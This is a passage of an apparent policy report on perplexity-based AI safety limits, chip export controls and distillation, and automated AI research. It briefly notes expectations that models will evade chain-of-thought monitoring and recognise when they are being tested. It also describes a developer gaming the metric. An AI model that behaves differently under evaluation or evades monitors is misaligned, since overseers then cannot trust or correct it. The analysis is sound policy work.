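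His strongest evidence is from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says groundbreaking results began to appear once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he warns that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. OpenAI's log-perplexity had already fallen much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

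In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the figures and thinks log-perplexity is a good candidate for one measure of progress. But he doubts that the mathematics example shows cause and effect. OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so a fall in log-perplexity would coincide with better mathematics even if something else caused the improvement.

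Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. His table of past values is therefore only a record, and his window is extrapolated from a handful of points. The window gives a regulator a rough idea of when to expect surprises, but not of whether they will be in biology, hacking or something harmless.

#### How big is the next step?

How much a step matters also depends on the floor, E, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and, according to Mint's *Explained*, expects progress to look slower near the floor while small gains bring larger leaps in intelligence.

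Even for Chinchilla, whose data outsiders have examined in detail, the floor is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and estimated the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The 0.13 difference is larger than the distance from 0.76 to Pachocki's window.

### Three years in which the number barely moved

On Zvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and log-perplexity had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

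Capability jumped sharply several times during the flat period. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, who called this a surprising "step-function increase". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public set of puzzles, which may account for part of the gain.

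Mathematicians were also surprised. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in November 2024, the best models solved about 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than ten times as high (Romero, 2025, *AI Is Learning to Reason. Humans May Be Holding It Back*). A regulator watching only log-perplexity would have had no reason to expect this jump.

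A less dramatic example comes from programming. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, felt that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed an "invisible capability line" in November 2025, when an incremental improvement suddenly let them solve much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026). This is one user's impression, but it fits Schaeffer's explanation well, since a little more reliability at each step can turn a failed project into a finished one. GPT-5.2 was also still in the flat part of OpenAI's series.

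Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how much reasoning contributed. The best score rose more than 13 points in eleven months, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Some of those 6 points must have come from post-training, so pretraining probably contributed even less.

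#### More compute and less capability

In the opposite case, OpenAI spent heavily on pretraining and got less than it had hoped for. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports from late 2024 that a large model called Orion improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released a little over five months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published either total. If the estimate is right, better post-training made up for the smaller total, and a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

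The compute spent on large models may still be useful. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in house to generate data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI reports that SemiAnalysis hinted at a similar role for Orion. If so, part of the compute behind a released model may have gone into training a larger, unreleased one.

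#### Was the ability there all along?

Pachocki can reply that reasoning needed a good base model. He told *Nature* in 2025 that reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. In the new essay, he says GPT-4's ability to use written reasoning productively led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On this view, GPT-4's pretraining had already supplied much of the capability that o3 and GPT-5 later showed, and post-training took two more years to draw it out.

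That is quite plausible, since RL seems to make many existing skills more reliable. But it makes log-perplexity much less useful as a warning. If a base model can hold undiscovered abilities for two years or more, its log-perplexity may help predict what developers will eventually get out of it, but is very little help in predicting when they will do so.

If OpenAI still has GPT-4's original weights, it could test the claim by giving that base model the same post-training as GPT-5.2 and comparing the results. If the old model came close, regulators would have to treat any base model at 0.91 as a potential GPT-5.2 and set limits well before its skills became visible. If it did much worse, newer base models must have improved in ways that log-perplexity on OpenAI's code doesn't capture.

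#### Is the flat stretch real?

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o's has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average error per token even if the total error stays the same. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's score of 0.91 would become 0.96. A later model scoring 0.91 would then be about 5% better than GPT-4, but the graph would show no progress. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

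Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Code is also a narrow test, because a developer that put more code into its training data could lower this number without making the model any better at biology.

Pretraining could have improved a lot even if the line were completely flat. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, and OpenAI may have used those savings to build smaller, cheaper models with the same error. The errors on the graph may therefore be well above the lowest OpenAI could have reached.

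### Thinking longer with the same weights

Log-perplexity does not capture reasoning because the base model has to predict each token of an existing text immediately, without writing notes first. In use, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

This helps because the model produces each token in one pass through the network, and one pass can do only a limited amount of computation. A model that answers 47 × 36 at once has to do the whole calculation without writing down any steps. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can read those numbers back and just add them to get 1,692. In a longer problem, it can also check its work, notice a mistake and try another approach. None of this changes the weights, although RL beforehand makes the model much better at using the extra tokens.

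Another method is to run the model many times and pick the most common answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained almost 16 percentage points on a mathematics competition this way.

Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. The model in the worked example has 100 billion, so it uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes about 10^16, or a hundred times as much. Training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP either way, so a law that counts only training compute gives the same prediction for both uses.

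Users can often choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a setting for reasoning effort, with a new "minimal" level for customers who want faster answers. A safety test at a low setting could therefore miss what the model can do at a high one.

Longer reasoning gets expensive quickly. o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest's $10,000 compute limit. Another configuration used 172 times as much compute and scored 87.5%, a gain of 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued, the next 11.8 points would take another 172-fold increase, to nearly 30,000 times the original compute.

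Companies usually plot such results on charts where each step along the horizontal axis means ten times more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people have misread these charts and become too excited. A straight line on one of them means that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though it looks like steady progress.

The expense limits how many people can use a capability, but it doesn't stop a well-funded group from reaching it once. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 with enough repeated attempts or reasoning at run time. The numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has established a hundredfold saving as a general rule. Repeated attempts help most when somebody can check the answers, as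 with a program or a proof. For an important decision that nobody can check, they may only produce a range of opinions.

### Tokens, bytes and a fair comparison

A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that log-perplexity per token is not comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

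Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each has a total error of 200. The first company's system splits the passage into 250 tokens, and the second company's splits it into 320:

200 / 250 = 0.80

200 / 320 = 0.625

With a limit of 0.70, the first company could keep training, while the second would already be well past the limit. The difference comes entirely from how they split the text.

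Measuring per byte solves this particular problem. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one. If the passage has 1,000 bytes, both models have an error of 0.2 per byte, or about 0.29 in bits per byte, the unit researchers normally use. According to Manheim, several OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard to make. He agrees that the proposal leaves room for one, but thinks a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

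Both models must still predict the same text. If one company tests on tidy code and another on legal arguments, their errors per byte aren't comparable. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission, and splitting the text in the same way. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft says is in the same range as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access a special case and said that comparisons between other companies might need bits per byte and different test data.

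A shared test would need text from many fields and languages. Developers would have to keep that text out of their training data, which would be very hard if everyone had a copy. An independent body could instead hold the text and run each company's base model on it.

Measuring errors per byte also doesn't account for post-training or run-time reasoning, so two models with identical errors per byte could still have very different abilities, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 did.

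### What the proposed limits would do

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and later limits would work the same way. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as log-perplexity falls, and expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

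OpenAI has also published a company statement calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and monitoring would be the main criterion for the first. OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes to use it alongside other evaluations.

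So far, the agreement is mostly a plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

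A limit on log-perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute. When a better method lets a developer reach the same error with a tenth of the compute, a limit in FLOP becomes ten times too loose, while a limit on log-perplexity is as strict as before. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made much the same point in a comment that Zvi quotes. The employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking for himself, thinks perplexity is better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

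A developer can also forecast the final error before a training run and measure it during the run, so it could stop before crossing the threshold, whereas tests of finished models come too late for that.

#### Getting round the limit

But a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through post-training and longer reasoning. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training. Manheim agrees that limiting pretraining alone wouldn't be enough.

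Distillation widens the gap between how well a model predicts text and how well it solves problems. DeepSeek reported that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on worked answers from R1, solved 55.5% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The small model is very unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at predicting text in general, so a perplexity limit strict enough to stop it would also have stopped GPT-4o.

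Stein-Perlman also thinks log-perplexity is easy to manipulate. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want this score to look bad. Suppose a developer altered a model so that it always gave 10% of its probability to nonsense tokens. Its log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which would take a model from 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, to almost 0.80. The developer could ignore the nonsense tokens when using the model and lose nothing. An inspector with access to the model's probabilities would easily catch this trick, but a developer could find subtler ones. Manheim thinks that, except by deliberate sabotage, log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

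Stein-Perlman's broader objection is that a limit on models wouldn't limit research. Developers could spend a two-year pause finding better methods and then apply them all at once when it ended, or someone could steal the methods and break the pause. He would rather cap compute, which would also slow experiments, or require a delay before developers deploy new systems.

These problems matter less for early warning than for pacing. Before a large training run, a developer could give a regulator its forecast of log-perplexity, and an unusually large predicted drop would be a reason to prepare more tests and tighter security. The regulator would then need to test the model at its highest reasoning setting, and again after any major change in post-training. Such testing could have revealed o3's results in mathematics before the public got access to the model, though it wouldn't have predicted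 them.

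## What withholding chips from China has shown

Common limits on log-perplexity are only a proposal, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. These export controls are the largest real test of whether withholding an input to AI holds back capability. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones, a smaller gap than their shortage of chips would suggest. This is partly because they learn from American models, which makes it harder to tell what the controls have achieved.

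### What the rules cover

The controls of October 2022 restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and other rules make those chips hard for China to replace. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need.

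The controls have always had gaps. At first Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip suited to running models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that US officials took months to act on warnings about the H20, despite evidence that it helped with reasoning. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, a much better chip, but Beijing wanted to protect China's own chip industry and told its AI companies to hold off. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the limits.

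Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, they had about 2,400, enough to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model in about 25 days at the speed in the earlier worked example.

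The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, or about twenty other countries, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. With 750 chips, training the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example would take nearly a year.

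Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get one, so the rule may not have its full effect until 2027.

### Turning compute into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effect of copying through distillation. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from compute, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

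80,000 Hours describes the benefit of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. All these figures fit a simple formula, in which R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)

Sixteen is four doublings, which gives 13 months. Four is two doublings, which gives 6.5.

Doubling every 3.25 months means that effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year, which is close to the historical trend. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, or about 4.5x a year, and the standard estimate is that better methods add a further factor of about 3x a year. The combined growth is 13.6x a year. If methods actually improve 6x a year, though, effective compute doubles every two and a half months, and a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only about ten months.

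The ratio matters even more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which draws on reports of 2025 spending, discusses an American compute advantage of only five to one. With that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 months, which is close to the lag researchers have measured and would leave almost no difference to attribute to distillation. Chinese laboratories may have fallen further behind in compute since then, but the two ratios also seem to measure different things, because IFP compares leading laboratories and *Why America Wins* compares countries.

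To estimate the effect of distillation, IFP relied on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In one case, 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The gain is large, but a small model's progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how many months distillation saves a company near the frontier across everything its models do. ChinaTalk itself calls the available evidence scarce.

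Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar conclusion, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's capabilities index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. The best score had recently been rising by about 1.2 points a month, so the 7.4-point gap amounted to about six months of progress.

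A single comparison like this is very rough, because Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.2 alone is more than eight points wide, equivalent to nearly seven months of progress.

Other estimates are similar. The British AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). A joint American and British government assessment found that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about six months behind in hacking ability, as Chris McGuire notes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

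All of these estimates probably understate the American lead, because they count from a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks DeepSeek looked closer to the American companies than it was because it released R1 as soon as the model was usable, before fixing known problems.

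ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which makes the true gap about nine months. That doesn't fit IFP's figures very well. If compute alone explains a 13-month lead, distillation and every other kind of help have shortened it by only four months. If distillation is worth 6.5 months, the lead without it would be more than 15 months.

### Why copying a model saves three inputs at once

When a model rarely solves a problem, reinforcement learning (RL) spends most of its compute on failed attempts. In distillation, a stronger model may supply a correct solution on its first try, and the student model can then learn from every step. Hindustan Times reports that American firms spend more than half their computing resources on RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils can get some of the results without doing that trial and error itself.

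The training itself takes little compute. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. One chip from the worked example could do that in ten days. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that much of the other computing happens in the American company's data centres, so Chinese developers can use their own chips for other work.

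Distillation saves data because the stronger model's answers become a training set that the student's company did not have to write. It saves expertise because those answers reflect what specialists taught that model. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Western laboratories in effect distil from people, by paying experts in medicine or finance to write down their reasoning, while Chinese laboratories distil from the resulting models.

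Beren doesn't think Chinese companies have to work this way, because China has plenty of experts who could write such data. If that is right, cutting off distillation would raise their costs and slow them down, but it wouldn't permanently prevent them from giving their models any skill.

#### What Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. Toner (2026) cites this disclosure in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. One of the firms, MiniMax, accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming. In September Anthropic reported that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, mostly about software engineering and other long tasks.

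Even 180 million messages, at 1,000 tokens each, would come to only 1.8 × 10^11 tokens, about 1% of what the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on. They are valuable because they show a strong model doing difficult work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute and campaigns for tighter controls. It believes that closing the gaps in the chip rules and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

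Independent evidence shows at least that distillation from American models is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

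Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it doesn't expect them to work indefinitely. This could test IFP's estimate. If the safeguards hold and distillation has narrowed the measured gap by 6.5 months, as IFP estimates, the gap should grow to about 13 months as older copied data loses its value. If the gap stays near seven months, distillation mattered less than IFP thinks. But the new rule on rented chips came at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

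### Other kinds of help

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after cyclists who ride close behind others to avoid the wind. A company a few months behind the leaders can read about methods that have already worked and wait for prices to fall. Sellers of expert-written datasets and RL environments charge the leaders a premium for new products, then often sell them much more cheaply months later. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, says that Chinese laboratories still buy such material because China's own industry for it is young.

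These channels often work together. According to McGuire, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American models. IFP's estimate separates only some of them:

| Channel | What the follower saves | Treatment in IFP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Compute, data and expertise | Separate, at about 6.5 months |
| Chips rented abroad | Nothing, but it gains compute | Included in the 16-fold ratio |
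| Smuggled chips | Nothing, but it gains compute | No separate figure |
| Published methods | Research and experiments | No separate figure |
| Resold datasets and RL environments | Money and expertise | No separate figure |
| Stolen methods or model weights | Research, or the whole training run | No separate figure |

ChinaTalk therefore suspects that American progress is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China. The effect of published methods is particularly hard to isolate, because the formula for the 13-month lead works only if both sides have equally good methods. If Chinese laboratories had to discover everything themselves, they might be much more than 13 months behind.

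### Are Chinese laboratories simply more efficient?

The gap may also be small because scarcity made Chinese researchers inventive. DeepSeek claimed to have spent about $6 million training the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, while American companies were spending tens of millions. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think the export controls pushed DeepSeek to use memory better and to train on synthetic data.

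The $6 million figure is weak evidence for this view, because the reported cost of a training run usually excludes the experiments that led to it. Zvi adds that R1 came when RL still needed little compute, and he expected DeepSeek's compute shortage to hurt it more later. But Chinese laboratories have produced real inventions. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in efficiency research, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

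Anson Ho of Epoch AI replies that there is no obvious reason why laboratories with little compute would find better methods faster than those with a lot. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and some methods help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that better methods don't close a gap if both sides get them. If two companies both become three times as efficient, the one that started with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth of its rival's effective compute.

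Methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers soon had reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American companies can use its ideas too.

Chinese laboratories would need to be about 3.6 times as efficient as American ones to reduce a 13-month gap to seven months without any distillation. An advantage of that size is possible at a given moment, and Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by more, but the Chinese laboratories would have to keep it for years while their rivals read their papers. Greater efficiency probably explains some of their success, particularly at DeepSeek, but by Ho's argument it is unlikely to explain most of it.

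### How much the controls have done

Export controls are only part of the reason for the compute gap. *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. By the same formula, the higher price corresponds to about two months and the lower spending to about 6.5.

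This probably understates the effect of the controls, because companies that can't buy the chips they want will spend less on chips. But Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited capital, along with the export controls, is a reason Chinese laboratories, particularly startups, are short of compute. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even if the United States lifted every restriction, Chinese companies couldn't soon afford to buy as many chips as American companies do.

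There is more direct evidence that enforcement matters. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a late November 2026 Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Data centres elsewhere in Asia reportedly had spare chips, which suggests that the rule was keeping Chinese customers from using existing hardware.

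Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months. It made that forecast within weeks of the rule, and one company's delay could have other causes. The evidence from all four years, though, fairly clearly suggests that withholding chips delays followers. It hasn't contained capabilities for long, since a Chinese model has usually matched each American one within a year.

### If the leader slowed down

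People often cite China as a reason not to slow American AI development, assuming that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and overtake American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer argue that this depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States, since only the homegrown part would continue unchanged. The present gap between Chinese and American models therefore can't settle the question.

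If American companies halved their rate of progress and Chinese companies kept their current pace from seven months behind, the Chinese companies would catch up in 14 months. But if their own resources would leave them 13 months behind, they would need 26 months, because copying a slower leader would help them less. Even 26 months may be too low, since American laboratories would also produce fewer new methods for others to adopt.

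ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. If American companies held each model back for six months of safety tests, for example, Chinese companies would also get it six months later. Giving up compute might be less of a setback than it seems, because capability rises with each doubling of compute. By the formula above, laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead.

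These arguments depend on trailing companies continuing to copy the leaders. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, is that he thinks copying Claude can help ByteDance catch up but not get ahead. If other Chinese companies stop distilling, whether by choice or because American companies shut them out, Chinese progress could slow at first and later become more independent.

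The Chinese case also cannot show how fast American companies would advance under a cap on compute. Chinese laboratories have coped with fewer chips partly by learning from stronger models, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. A cap might therefore hold back such a company more than the controls have held back China. But the company would start with many more chips and could use them to try more new methods.

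## Can AI researchers replace human experts without more compute?

Trying new methods takes researchers as well as chips, and AI systems already do part of the researchers' work. If they could do all of it, a developer could add the equivalent of thousands of experts by running more copies of a model on chips it already owned. The developer's progress might then speed up even under a strict limit on hardware, unless it lacked something else, such as suitable data or compute for experiments.

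### From a few experts to thousands of copies

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems find better methods, which produce more capable systems that find the next methods sooner. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware. Each round gets harder, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion is plausible because they estimate that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown.

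The number of copies could be very large. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second in training. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so suppose they deliver a tenth of that. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 2 million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second. Anthropic already runs more than that. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents can't yet do everything a human researcher does, but the hardware for a large AI workforce already exists.

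Human expertise is hard to ration, but outsiders can see some of it when companies recruit. A company can add AI researchers without hiring anyone, though it needs chips to run them. Once AI did all the research, a government that halved the company's chips would halve both its workforce and its experiments. But any improvement in efficiency would let the company run more copies on its remaining chips, and counting the chips wouldn't reveal the increase. Eth and Davidson warn that in a software intelligence explosion, measures of computing power would soon be out of date for the leading developers. Governments would have to follow the companies' research and test the systems the companies use internally.

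### When labour is plentiful and compute is not

Whether fixed hardware holds back AI researchers depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the following formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the amount of effective research, K is research compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight given to compute. The exponent r determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution:

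s = 1 / (1 − r)

If s is 2, for example, a company uses about 2% more compute per worker when the price of compute falls 1% relative to wages.

With a = 0.5 and one unit of each input, Y is 1. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero, and Y can't rise above 0.5^(1/r). This ceiling is 2 when s is 0.5 (r = −1) and 16 when s is 0.8 (r = −0.25). There is no ceiling when s is 1 or more.

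| Elasticity (s) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

If s were 0.5, a government could cap research compute and be confident that the pace of research would at most double, however many AI researchers a company used. At 0.8, the cap would still limit the pace, but a company could in principle do a year's research in a little over three weeks. Above 1, a cap on experiments alone would do very little to stop a company with plenty of AI labour.

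### Four companies and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure s from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper. If a company switches heavily to compute when its price falls, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. They collected 27 company-years of estimates of headcount, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

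Their first version of the model uses the raw amount of research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above the level at which the ceiling disappears. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It therefore divides research compute by the compute used to train the company's models, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

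The same history can produce both answers. For example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs and the research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. In the first version, companies use 100 times as much compute per employee when it becomes ten times cheaper, so s is 2. In the second version, a near-frontier experiment takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee, so s is 0.

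Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. It changed enormously, which counts against that version. But the second version depends more heavily on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

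The data therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling. They also come from a period when humans did nearly all research, and they treat all researchers as equivalent, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if researchers became much faster or more able.

### Davidson's replies

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use estimates of s from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts s at about 0.7, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today on fixed hardware. Other economic estimates imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

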